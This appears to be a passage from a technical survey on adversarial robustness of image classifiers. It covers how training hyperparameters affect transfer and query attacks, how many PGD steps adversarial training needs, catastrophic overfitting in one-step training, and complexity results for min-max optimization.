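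### Two attackers, opposite learning rates

The best value of a setting can depend on the attacker, even for an ordinary defence. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied two attackers who cannot see the model's weights. A transfer attacker trains substitute networks and makes perturbations that fool them, hoping the same perturbations will fool the target. A query attacker sends inputs to the target and uses the scores it returns to improve the perturbation.

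Zimmer and Karame trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time. They tested single networks and ensembles of three, five or seven, whose outputs they averaged. In some ensembles they trained every network on all the training data, and in others they trained each on a separate share. Both attackers had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and attacked 1,000 images. The query attacker could send up to 500 queries per image, and the transfer attacker used ten substitute models trained with default settings.

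The table shows accuracy for a single network and for an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a separate, similarly distributed share of the data. The default learning rate is 0.1.

| Learning rate | Single: clean | Single: transfer | Single: query | Ensemble: clean | Ensemble: transfer | Ensemble: query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
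| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

Zimmer and Karame report that lowering the learning rate improves robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, and raising it improves robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. Both figures come from this ensemble and are percentage-point differences between the best and worst values in the range. Compared with the default, a learning rate of 0.001 raises robustness to transfer attacks by 59 points, but lowers robustness to query attacks by 16 points and accuracy on clean images by 9. Raising the rate above the default doesn't help this ensemble against either type of attack.

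The trade-off on ImageNet went in the same direction but was worse. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

The gap is also large for the single network. At the default rate, the transfer attack fooled it on essentially every image, so its robust accuracy is about zero. The query attack left 26% accuracy only because 500 queries were too few. That figure may be enough for a designer who can enforce such a limit, but it is little evidence of how the network would hold up against an attacker with more access.

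### Why the learning rate matters

Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to how smooth the trained network is. Gradient descent cannot settle in a valley whose curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size, the same limit as for x². Without momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 therefore limits the curvature to about 20, while 0.001 allows up to about 2,000. Networks in sharper valleys also tend to have a loss that curves more as the input changes, which Zimmer and Karame confirmed on 100 images.

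For query attacks, they use an existing bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

‖δ‖ ≥ c/G − 2Hc²/G³

Here c is how much the loss must rise, G is the length of the loss gradient and H is the largest curvature of the loss, all measured at the input. With c = 1 and G = 4, the bound is 0.25 − H/32, which guarantees a distance of 0.22 when H = 1, 0.125 when H = 4, and nothing once H reaches 8. Smoother networks therefore get a better guarantee, which agrees with their higher accuracy under query attacks.

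For transfer attacks, they give an upper bound on the probability P that a perturbation made for the substitute also fools the target:

P ≤ r₁/(m₁ − εB₁q − H₁ε²) + r₂/(m₂ − εB₂q − H₂ε²), with q = 1 + √((1 + s)/2)

Subscript 1 marks the substitute network and subscript 2 the target. For each network, r is its average loss, m is the smallest loss it assigns to a wrong label, B is a limit on the length of its gradient, and H is its largest curvature. The similarity s is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients. The bound holds only when both denominators are positive.

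Zimmer and Karame conclude that a less smooth target lowers this bound. But greater curvature (a larger H₂) on its own shrinks the denominator and raises the bound, so their conclusion holds only if s falls enough to compensate. In their measurements, the median cosine fell from about 0.25 at high learning rates to near 0 at low ones. With r = 0.05, m = 3, B = 2, ε = 0.5 and initially H = 2 for both networks, the bound still rises from 0.14 to 0.23 if s falls from 0.25 to 0 while H₂ doubles to 4.

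The bound does not establish the effect, and it cannot be used to choose a learning rate. The measured cosines are better evidence, and they suggest that a low learning rate helps because the target's gradients no longer resemble those of the substitutes. But an attacker who suspects a low learning rate could train substitutes with one too. Zimmer and Karame did not test this, so their gain of up to 64 points may not hold against an adaptive transfer attacker.

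### Tuning for both attackers

Zimmer and Karame then tuned all four settings together. They used a genetic search to test 100 configurations, scoring each by its clean accuracy and by the lower of its two accuracies under attack. They chose the most robust configuration that lost at most 5 points of clean accuracy compared with a single network. For a single network, this configuration had 51% accuracy under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks, compared with averages of 8% and 28% over all the configurations in the earlier experiments.

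This configuration largely removes the conflict between the two attacks tested. It uses a learning rate of 0.13, slightly above the default, a very small weight decay and a batch size of 1,024. The best configuration for five networks trained on similarly distributed shares had a much lower learning rate of 0.0017, a large weight decay and a batch size of 32. A rule that set only the learning rate would have missed at least one of these configurations.

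Adversarial training still did much better, at 69% and 68% for a single network with almost the same clean accuracy. Its advantage averaged 21 points across all set-ups and both attacks, so tuning ordinary training does not replace it. Adversarial training does take more compute, however, at up to 40 GPU hours per model.

### Attacks have settings too

An attack has a step size, a number of steps and a loss to maximise, and poor choices make the defence look stronger than it is. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) automated these choices for an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. They built 12 versions of the attack from different losses and optimisers, and ran a search program for 32 trials on each. For 12 robust models, they tuned the attack on one set of images and measured the outcome on 1,000 others.

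The tuned attack left accuracy 1.9 to 3.9 points lower than the same attack with default settings. The default attack overstated the accuracy of all nine CIFAR-10 models by similar amounts, so both attacks ranked them in the same order and a designer would have picked the same model with either. This may not hold for a purifier or a detector, because all nine models were robustly trained and presumably had usable gradients.

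The best attack settings differ between models, so tuning the attack for each one makes the search take longer. Tuning one version took 263 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run of the attack. At that rate, tuning all 12 versions for each of the 320 configurations in Mendes and colleagues' smaller grid would take about 280 hours.

### How far a standard set of attacks helps

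Designers can reduce the problem by using a strong, standard set of attacks. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient attack and a random search that needs no gradients. It counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds, so a setting can inflate the measured robustness only if all four fail. Multiplying the network's scores by k = 100 would do little to inflate it, because one of the PGD versions uses a ratio of score differences, which the multiplication doesn't change, and the random search doesn't use the loss gradient at all.

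For adversarially trained models, a standard attack may be almost as good as a tuned one. Mura and colleagues compared their tuned attack with the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. Their best result beat the better PGD version on ten of the 12 models, by at most 1.4 points, and was 0.2 points worse on the other two.

The designer has to run the set during the search, though. Testing only the winner with it may reveal a bad choice, but cannot recover a better candidate that the search has already discarded. The quality of the attack code also matters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies unverified code and unequal computing budgets as sources of misleading results, and offers a benchmark that ranks implementations under equal conditions.

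Standard attacks are less reliable for evaluating defences that act at test time. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) tests its method with a set of adaptive attacks, which it describes as stronger than AutoAttack for such defences. A standard set of attacks also covers only some norms and budgets. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another.

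Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be carefully tuned to a particular defence. A program can run AutoAttack on hundreds of candidate settings, but to test them adaptively, a researcher would have to study each one and design a new attack against it.

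## How many attack steps does adversarial training need?

For a linear classifier, adversarial training needs no search, because the weights already give the worst perturbation. Let w be the weights and let the label y be +1 or −1. The classifier is right when the margin y·(w·x) is positive, and the loss ℓ falls as the margin grows. The worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

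ℓ( y·(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ )

The designer can train on this formula directly. For example, if w = (0.5, −1, 0.25) and ε = 0.2, then ‖w‖₁ is 1.75 and the attack reduces every margin by 0.35. A margin of 0.6 falls to 0.25, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.44 to 0.58.

A single PGD step of size ε is enough here. With a smaller step size s, PGD needs ε/s steps to reach the edge of the budget from the clean input, and up to 2ε/s from a random starting point, which may lie at the opposite edge. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* that 12 steps of ε/6 in one direction can therefore reach the edge from anywhere. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues (ε = 8, steps of 2), this takes four steps from the clean image and at most eight from a random start, and they used seven. With their MNIST settings (ε = 0.3,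 steps of 0.01), it takes between 30 and 60, and they used 40. Both choices are roughly the number of steps needed to reach the edge in a straight line. More steps help only if the gradient changes direction along the way, and the smoothness constant L limits how fast it can change.

### Replacing the budget with a penalty

Sinha and colleagues use L to make the inner maximisation easy. They drop the hard budget and charge the attacker for distance instead. With a quadratic charge, the attacker looks for the input z that maximises

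ℓ(z) − (γ/2)·‖z − z₀‖²

Here z₀ is the clean input, and the designer picks the penalty γ. The loss can curve upwards at a rate of at most L, while the penalty term curves downwards at a rate of γ in every direction. If γ exceeds L, the whole expression curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ − L. It is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent can't get stuck elsewhere.

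Sinha and colleagues state that gradient ascent then converges linearly, which means that each step shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed factor. With a step size of 1/γ, the factor is easy to work out. One step gives

z_new = z + (1/γ)·[∇ℓ(z) − γ(z − z₀)] = z₀ + ∇ℓ(z)/γ

A step from the peak z* leads back to the peak, so z* = z₀ + ∇ℓ(z*)/γ. Subtracting this from the line above leaves z_new − z* = [∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z*)]/γ. Between any two inputs, the gradient changes by at most L times their distance, so

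‖z_new − z*‖ ≤ (L/γ)·‖z − z*‖

After k steps, the error is at most (L/γ)ᵏ times what it was at the start. To shrink it a thousandfold, the search needs log 1000 / log(γ/L) steps, rounded up:

| Penalty γ | Error factor per step, L/γ | Steps for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10L | 0.10 | 3 |
| 2L | 0.50 | 10 |
| 1.5L | 0.67 | 18 |
| 1.1L | 0.91 | 73 |
| 1.01L | 0.99 | 695 |
| L | 1.00 | No finite bound |

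A large penalty γ makes the search fast but adds little robustness. The peak lies at a distance of G/γ from the clean input, where G is the length of the loss gradient at the peak. Since γ must exceed L, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than G/L. If G is 4 and L is 2, for example, this limit is 2. With γ = 2L, the search finds a perturbation of length 1 in 10 steps. With γ = 1.1L, it finds one of length 1.8 but needs 73 steps.

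The designer also has to choose γ, which doesn't translate directly into a budget because each input moves a different distance. Sinha and colleagues trained with a chosen γ, measured the average squared length of the perturbations afterwards, and set the rival methods' budget to match. A designer who starts from a required ε would have to find the right γ by trial and error.

In practice, each search stops slightly below the peak. Theorem 2 of Sinha and colleagues shows what this does to training. Let F be the average penalised worst-case loss, as a function of the weights, and let e be the most by which a search falls short of the peak. After T weight updates with a suitable learning rate, the expected squared gradient, averaged over the updates, satisfies

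average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ v·√(8CD/T) + 2M²e/(γ − L)

Here v bounds the noise in the gradient, C is the smoothness constant of F, and D is how far F starts above its minimum. M bounds how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input changes. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second doesn't contain T, so only a better inner search can lower it.

For the same e, the floor is ten times as high at γ = 1.1L as at γ = 2L. Making e ten times smaller to compensate takes ten to twelve more steps at γ = 1.1L, because the shortfall near a peak grows with the square of the distance. Even without the floor, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen in a shallow valley.

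The argument fails for ReLU networks, because they have no finite L and finding their worst perturbation is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore used exponential linear units, which bend gradually at zero. L is also hard to estimate for a deep network, so they suggest computing the curvature at each training image as an approximate check. With the γ they chose, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the MNIST training images. This check comes after training, because the curvature depends on the weights.

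They ran 15 steps on every image instead of calculating the number from γ and L. With the step size used above, 15 steps guarantee a thousandfold reduction if γ is at least 1.59L. The trained networks matched or beat networks from other kinds of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks, but did worse against attacks with large budgets. Large budgets require a small γ, and once γ falls below L, the method has no guarantee either.

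### Keeping the budget and changing the loss

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove that PGD converges within a hard ℓ2 budget. They study a two-class network with one hidden layer and leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a slope a between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. The margin u is positive when the network classifies an input correctly. PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy log(1 + e^(−u)). Mianjy and Arora have it maximise the reflected loss −log(1 + e^u) instead, but still train the weights on cross-entropy.

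Both losses rise as the margin falls, so the same perturbation maximises both, but their gradients differ. At a margin of 2, the slope has magnitude 0.12 for the ordinary loss and 0.88 for the reflected loss. At a margin of −2, these values are reversed. The ordinary loss therefore gives the attacker its weakest gradient on images that the network classifies confidently, which is how multiplying the scores by 100 defeated PGD. The reflected loss gives its strongest gradient on those images.

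On an ordinarily trained network that tells the digit 0 from the digit 1, ℓ2 PGD raised the error rate to only 0.3% with the ordinary loss, but to 25.6% with the reflected loss. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient gave the same results with either loss, because reflection doesn't change the sign.

The proof also uses the concavity of the reflected loss in the margin. Suppose some perturbation δ* fools the network by at least β, measured after scaling the hidden weights to length 1. The proof tracks the squared distance between δ* and the attacker's current perturbation. A leaky ReLU network is linear wherever no hidden unit changes sign, so the gradient at the current perturbation correctly predicts the margin at δ*, except for the contribution of units that change sign between the two. If β is at least 2ε(1 − a), the prediction still captures at least half of the effect of δ*.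 Each step then brings the attacker closer to δ* unless the current perturbation already works well. The distance starts at no more than ε and can't fall below zero, so the attacker can't take many unsuccessful steps.

With the usual scaling of the output weights, the required number of attack steps is 8ε²‖W‖²/e, where ‖W‖ is the length of all the hidden weights taken as one vector and the target is a final error rate of at most 2e. For ε = 0.1, ‖W‖ = 10 and e = 0.05, this gives 160 steps. Doubling ‖W‖ raises the number to 640. Mianjy and Arora show that ‖W‖² grows at most in proportion to the number of weight updates, so the required number of steps can keep rising during training.

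The formula is loose at least when a = 1, because the network is then linear and one step of length ε is enough.

The step count holds for any data, but only for perturbations that fool the network by β or more. Mianjy and Arora note that finding one that only just changes the label can take unlimited time. Their guarantee for training as a whole also assumes that a flat boundary separates the two classes and that every input is further than ε from it, though they acknowledge that such data don't need a neural network.

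The method doesn't extend easily to more than two classes, because the attacker must then choose which wrong class to aim for. In the paper's counterexample, the three class scores are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0) and the budget is 0.3. The second class is the higher-scoring wrong class at that input, but no perturbation within the budget raises its score above the first class's. Raising x₂ to 0.3, however, gives the third class a score of 3, which exceeds the first class's score of 2.

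Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, also bound the number of steps, but only for a two-layer network with random weights, as at the start of training. They use a smooth version of ReLU and a squared-error loss. If the network is wide enough and the budget small enough, gradient ascent with step size s comes within a constant times √s of a local peak in a constant times 1/s² steps. Halving that distance therefore requires a quarter of the step size, which raises the bound to 16 times as many steps. The theorem doesn't specify either constant. The required width grows as d^2.5, where d is the number of input values, so for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, it is about 17 million hidden units times another unknown constant.

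### Stopping when the search has converged

Instead of fixing the number of steps in advance, a designer can measure how close each search is to finishing. Wang and colleagues use the quantity

c(x) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x − x₀)·g

where x₀ is the clean input, x is the perturbed one and g is the loss gradient at x. If the loss were linear with gradient g, the best perturbation would raise it by ε‖g‖₁, as with the linear classifier. The second term is the part of that rise that the current perturbation already achieves, so c is the gain still available.

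For two pixels with ε = 0.1, gradient g = (2, −1) and a current perturbation of (0.1, 0.05), the largest possible rise is 0.3 and the current rise is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so c = 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. The whole gap comes from the second pixel, which has moved in the wrong direction. If its perturbation changes to −0.1 and the gradient stays the same, c drops to zero.

If the loss is concave within the budget, no perturbation in the budget can raise it by more than c above the value the attack reached. Without concavity, c can be zero at a local maximum even when another perturbation in the budget gives a much higher loss. It is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, which can happen when a network's scores are multiplied by 100, so such a network could pass the test before PGD takes a step.

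On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that perturbed images with a lower c fooled the network more often. They also found that the attack need not converge well early in training. A network trained with a one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training data) ended up more robust than one trained with ten steps throughout.

Their training method therefore starts with a loose limit on c and tightens it. On CIFAR-10, the limit falls linearly from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. PGD stops changing an image once the image's c is below the limit, or after ten steps.

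This raised a small network's accuracy from 40.0% to 42.4% under 20 steps of PGD, and from 66.3% to 72.2% on clean images. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gain was only 0.9 points. A larger network gained 2.9 points under PGD and 0.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but lost 2.3 points on clean images. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to PGD.

Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence bound of the same form as Theorem 2, with a floor proportional to the largest c that the designer accepts. This is more practical than a floor that depends on the unknown shortfall e, because PGD can compute c as it runs. However, the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave throughout the budget, and their method has no penalty to enforce this. The designer still has to choose the starting limit, the epoch at which it reaches zero and the maximum number of steps.

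### Raising the number of steps on a schedule

Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, raise the number of steps without measuring convergence. If training lasts T epochs, the number of steps in epoch t is

K = K_min + (K_max − K_min)·t/T

PGD takes K steps of size τ/K, so the total distance it can travel is τ for any K. On CIFAR-10, K was raised from 2 to 10 with τ = 20/255, which lowered the step size from 10/255 to 2/255.

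The time a schedule saves can be predicted from its average number of attack steps. An attack step takes about as long as a weight update, so training with K attack steps should take K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. In the tests, ordinary training took 2,100 seconds and ten-step training took 23,108 seconds, which is 11 times as long. A schedule that goes from 2 to 10 steps averages about six, so it should take seven times as long as ordinary training, or 14,700 seconds, and the measured time was 14,309 seconds.

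| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under Carlini–Wagner | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 90.2% | 31.7% | 13.4% | 6,913 |
| 10 steps | 85.3% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 23,108 |
| Stopping rule of Wang and colleagues | 85.3% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 26,127 |
| Rising from 2 to 10 steps | 85.5% | 47.6% | 52.9% | 14,309 |

The rising schedule performed as well as ten fixed steps and took 62% as long. The stopping rule took longer than ten fixed steps, even though it can stop early. One likely reason is that PGD keeps processing each batch until every image in it has met the limit.

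To justify a rising schedule, Ye and colleagues treat it as a control problem. At each moment in training, the designer chooses the number and size of the steps so as to minimise the final loss under attack plus a charge for every step taken. They solve this exactly for a toy loss with one weight θ and one input x:

ℓ = θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/(θ² + 1)

The attacker's best choice is x = θ, which gives a loss of θ²/2, so training moves θ towards zero. As θ shrinks, the peak in x becomes sharper and the best step size, (θ² + 1)/2, falls. If θ starts at 3, the best step size falls from 5 to 0.5, and the number of steps rises tenfold because the total distance is fixed.

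Ye and colleagues saw a similar sharpening when they plotted the loss of a real network at the first and tenth epochs. In Mianjy and Arora's formula, the required number of steps can also rise, because the weights grow. These arguments support a rising schedule, but they don't determine where it should begin or end.

The control argument provides a score for comparing schedules, and an optimal schedule scores zero. On MNIST, a schedule from 5 to 40 steps scored 0.54 and reached 91.5% accuracy under attack in 698 seconds. A fixed schedule of 40 steps scored 1.20 and reached 90.6% in 1,086 seconds. But calculating the score requires a search over other step counts and sizes, and the result depends on the penalty per step, which the designer has to choose.

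Ye and colleagues prove that training with their schedule converges, again with an error floor. As they state the theorem, the floor depends on how far the perturbed image is from the clean one, not on how far it is from the worst-case image. Taking more attack steps doesn't lower this floor, so the theorem can't show that one schedule is better than another.

### How few steps work in practice

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps, then tested it with a strong attack that targets each wrong class in turn. Mianjy and Arora ran a similar comparison on a different network and tested it with 50 PGD steps from ten starting points. Both used a perturbation budget of 8/255 for training and testing.

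| Attack steps in training | Qin and colleagues: clean | Qin and colleagues: under attack | Mianjy and Arora: clean | Mianjy and Arora: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | 87.7% | 34.2% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | – | – |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| 32 | – | – | 77.9% | 48.9% |

In the first experiment four steps were almost as good as 16, but in the second they were almost 15 points worse. The networks, training schedules and test attacks all differed, so the cause is unclear. Four steps is not a safe general rule, and MNIST can need many more. Ye and colleagues measured 68.1% accuracy under attack on MNIST after training with ten steps, 85.2% with 20 and 90.6% with 40.

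Mianjy and Arora also varied the training budget while keeping the test budget at 8/255. At a training budget of 2/255, training with four steps was 0.3 points worse than with 16 steps. The gap grew to 7 points at 4/255, 15 at 8/255 and 27 at 16/255. This agrees with the theory above, in which larger perturbations need longer searches. Replacing the ordinary loss with the reflected one made no significant difference in these tests.

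Qin and colleagues explain the failure of one- and two-step training by the shape of the loss. They measure how far it departs from a straight-line prediction within the budget:

N = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g |

where g is now the gradient at the clean input x. After training with one or two steps, N was around 10. With four or more, it was around 0.1, so the loss was nearly linear.

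When N is small, one attack step is enough. The straight-line prediction rises by at most ε‖g‖₁ within the budget, and a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign achieves that rise. The true loss can differ from the prediction by up to N both at the point this step reaches and at the worst point, so a one-step attack falls short of the worst case by at most 2N. This bound is about 0.2 for the networks trained with four or more steps, but about 20 for the others, which is too loose to be useful. Qin and colleagues estimated N with a 50-step search, but finding N is a non-concave maximisation, so the true value may be higher.

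The number of steps is therefore hard to calculate from the shape of the loss, which itself depends on how many steps are used in training. A few steps would be enough on a network already trained with many, but a single step fails on a network trained with only one. A designer who measured N or L before training would not have the value for the trained network.

Qin and colleagues avoid some of the extra steps by adding N to the training loss as a penalty. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way with two steps kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with zero for ordinary two-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, two steps with the penalty gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, while 30 steps of ordinary adversarial training gave 39.7%. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. The designer has to tune two added weights in the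 loss, one for N and one for the size of the gradient term.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

One-step training can work for many epochs and then fail abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rises rapidly. A designer who measures accuracy only under that attack would think the model was improving. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that robust accuracy declines gradually in ordinary adversarial overfitting.

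A one-dimensional example shows how the two accuracies can differ. Suppose the budget is 1 and the loss along some direction is 1 + sin(πδ). At the clean input, where δ = 0, the loss is 1 and the gradient is positive, so the one-step attack jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is still 1. Two steps of 0.25 would have reached δ = 0.5, where the loss is 2. One-step training uses only the loss at the end of the jump, so it can reduce that loss by bending the loss surface in this way, without lowering the peak at δ = 0.5.

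If the loss surface bends a little more, the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. With a loss of 1 + sin(1.2πδ), for example, the jump to δ = 1 lowers the loss to 0.41. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such cases abnormal adversarial examples. It reports that a few of them appear before the collapse, and that adding a penalty to discourage them prevents the collapse with negligible extra computation.

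Other recent papers offer different explanations of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found that, during the collapse, a network almost completely forgets the features it uses for more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. These explanations could all be true, since a change in the weights can alter both the features and the shape of the loss.

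*SORA* groups the remedies by how they work. Some start the attack from a random point or add more noise, some adapt the step size during training or to each image, and others add a penalty to the loss. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) offers a framework for comparing them fairly. Most of the remedies add a setting of their own, such as the amount of noise or the weight of the penalty, so tuning may take up some of the time saved by using fewer attack steps. Running several steps of PGD on a few validation images after each epoch takes little time by comparison, and it reveals a collapse soon enough to go back to an earlier copy of the weights.

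## Why is there no general bound on the number of steps for non-convex models?

The step counts in the previous section all hold only under special conditions, such as a penalty larger than the smoothness constant L or a network with one hidden layer. A general bound would have to hold for any smooth loss, and whether one exists depends on what the search has to find.

A bound does exist for finding a local peak of the loss with the weights held fixed. A step of size 1/L along the gradient g raises a smooth loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). If the loss can rise by at most B in total, the gradient must shrink to some small length η within 2LB/η² steps. For L = 1, B = 1 and η = 0.1, that is 200 steps, regardless of the number of pixels in the input. A limited perturbation budget complicates the argument, but the number of steps still grows no faster than 1/η².

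A local maximum of the loss may be far below the global maximum, and finding the global maximum can be intractable even for a network with one hidden layer. Adversarial training also has to adjust the weights, and when the attack and the weights both change, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially.

### Three classes of min-max problem

Theorists measure the difficulty of these problems by the number of queries needed to solve them. One query returns the value of a function f and its gradient at one point, so each PGD step takes one query. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about the first two classes in the table and settles the third. Here d is the number of variables each player controls, and η is the accuracy required of the solution, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε.

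| Class of problem | What the method finds | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convex–concave | A global solution | Polynomial in d and log(1/η) |
| Non-convex–concave | A local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/η |
| Non-convex–non-concave | An approximate stationary point | Exponential in d or 1/η |

The difference between the first two rows is already large. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.001 triples log(1/η), but multiplies 1/η² by 10,000.

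The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in a grid search. A stationary point always exists, and if the gradient changes smoothly, any point close enough to it is an approximate solution, so trying every point on a fine enough grid will find one. With ten values per variable, the grid has 100 points if each of the two players has one variable, but 10²⁰ if each has ten. According to the last row, no method can avoid exponential growth for some functions.

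### What counts as a solution

Suppose x minimises f and y maximises it, and let gₓ and g_y be the gradients of f with respect to each. The pair (x, y) is an η-approximate stationary point if

−gₓ·(x′ − x) ≤ η and g_y·(y′ − y) ≤ η

for every x′ and y′ that the players may choose. In other words, if f kept its current slope, neither player could gain more than η by moving anywhere within the limits. The attacker's half of this condition is the same as c ≤ η, where c is the gap that Wang and colleagues measure to decide when PGD can stop.

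For example, let f = xy, minimised over x and maximised over y, with both variables between −1 and 1. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.05, the slope for x is 0.05, so the best move for x, to −1, gives a gain of 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055. The slope for y is 0.1, so the best move for y, to 1, gives a gain of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The point is therefore stationary to within 0.095. The exact stationary point is (0, 0).

### Why gradient descent–ascent can cycle

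The obvious method is gradient descent–ascent, which moves x against its gradient and y along its own. For f = xy and step size s, one step goes from (x, y) to (x − sy, y + sx). This multiplies the squared distance from the solution, (0, 0), by 1 + s², so the point moves further away with every step. With s = 0.1, it circles the solution about once every 63 steps and ends each lap 37% further out, until it reaches the edge of the allowed region.

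This can't happen when both players minimise. With small enough steps, every step lowers f, so the players never return to an earlier point, and they stop when f can fall no further. That reasoning gave the limit of 200 steps above. When the players have opposite aims, one lowers f and the other raises it again. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) constructs a long path on which the same few values of f keep recurring, so the value at a point is almost no guide to how far along the path it is.

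Cycling does not prove that a problem is hard. Methods can cycle on the convex–concave function xy, yet averaging the points of the first lap, starting at a distance of 1 from the solution, gives a point within about 0.06 of it. To rule out a general bound, one has to show that no other method works either.

### Hardness when the players share constraints

The first results of this kind compare min-max problems with a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution that may be hard to find. The standard problem in this class, End-of-a-Line, can be described with 2ⁿ rooms, each with at most one entrance and one exit, and a short program that gives the next and previous room for any room. One room has an exit but no entrance. The corridor that starts there must end somewhere, so at least one other room has only one door, and the task is to find such a room. Following the corridor always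 works, but with n = 100 it could take about 10³⁰ steps.

Nobody knows a method that solves every case of End-of-a-Line in time polynomial in n. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would also let us solve End-of-a-Line and every other problem in PPAD quickly, including computing Nash equilibria. Computer scientists think such a method is unlikely to exist but have not proved it impossible.

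Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard and can take exponentially many queries, but their proof needs joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits the other's. Adversarial training has no such constraints, because the attacker may use the whole budget whatever the weights are.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a simpler proof that shows what the joint constraint does. They start from a linear function F(z) = Dz + c, for which it is PPAD-hard to find a point z in a box such that F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every other z′ in the box. They then set

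f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x)

The gradient of f with respect to y is −F(x), and the gradient with respect to x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y. If a joint constraint keeps x and y close, this extra term is negligible, so a stationary point of f solves the problem defined by F. Without the constraint, the proof fails. The problem then falls into the second row of the table, because f is linear and therefore concave in y, and it needs only polynomially many queries.

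### Hardness when each player has its own constraints

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even if each player has its own constraints, as in adversarial training. The proof combines two PPAD-hard problems in one function, so that any sufficiently accurate stationary point solves at least one of them. This was needed because f could not simply be used to hold x and y together, since if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away.

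The first problem, Pure-Circuit, is to label every node of a logic circuit with loops as 0, 1 or undefined so that all the gates are satisfied. The output of a NOR gate, for example, must be 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each node its own group of x and y variables. The node counts as 1 if x and y are far apart and as 0 if they are close.

The second problem is the one posed by F. Each node has a term containing F, multiplied by the value that its gate should produce from its inputs:

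- If the gate should produce 0, the term with F vanishes. The rest of f allows a stationary point only where x and y are close, so the node correctly reads 0.
- If the gate should produce 1, the term with F is active. Either x and y are far apart and the node correctly reads 1, or x and y are close in some part of the group, which gives a solution to the problem posed by F.

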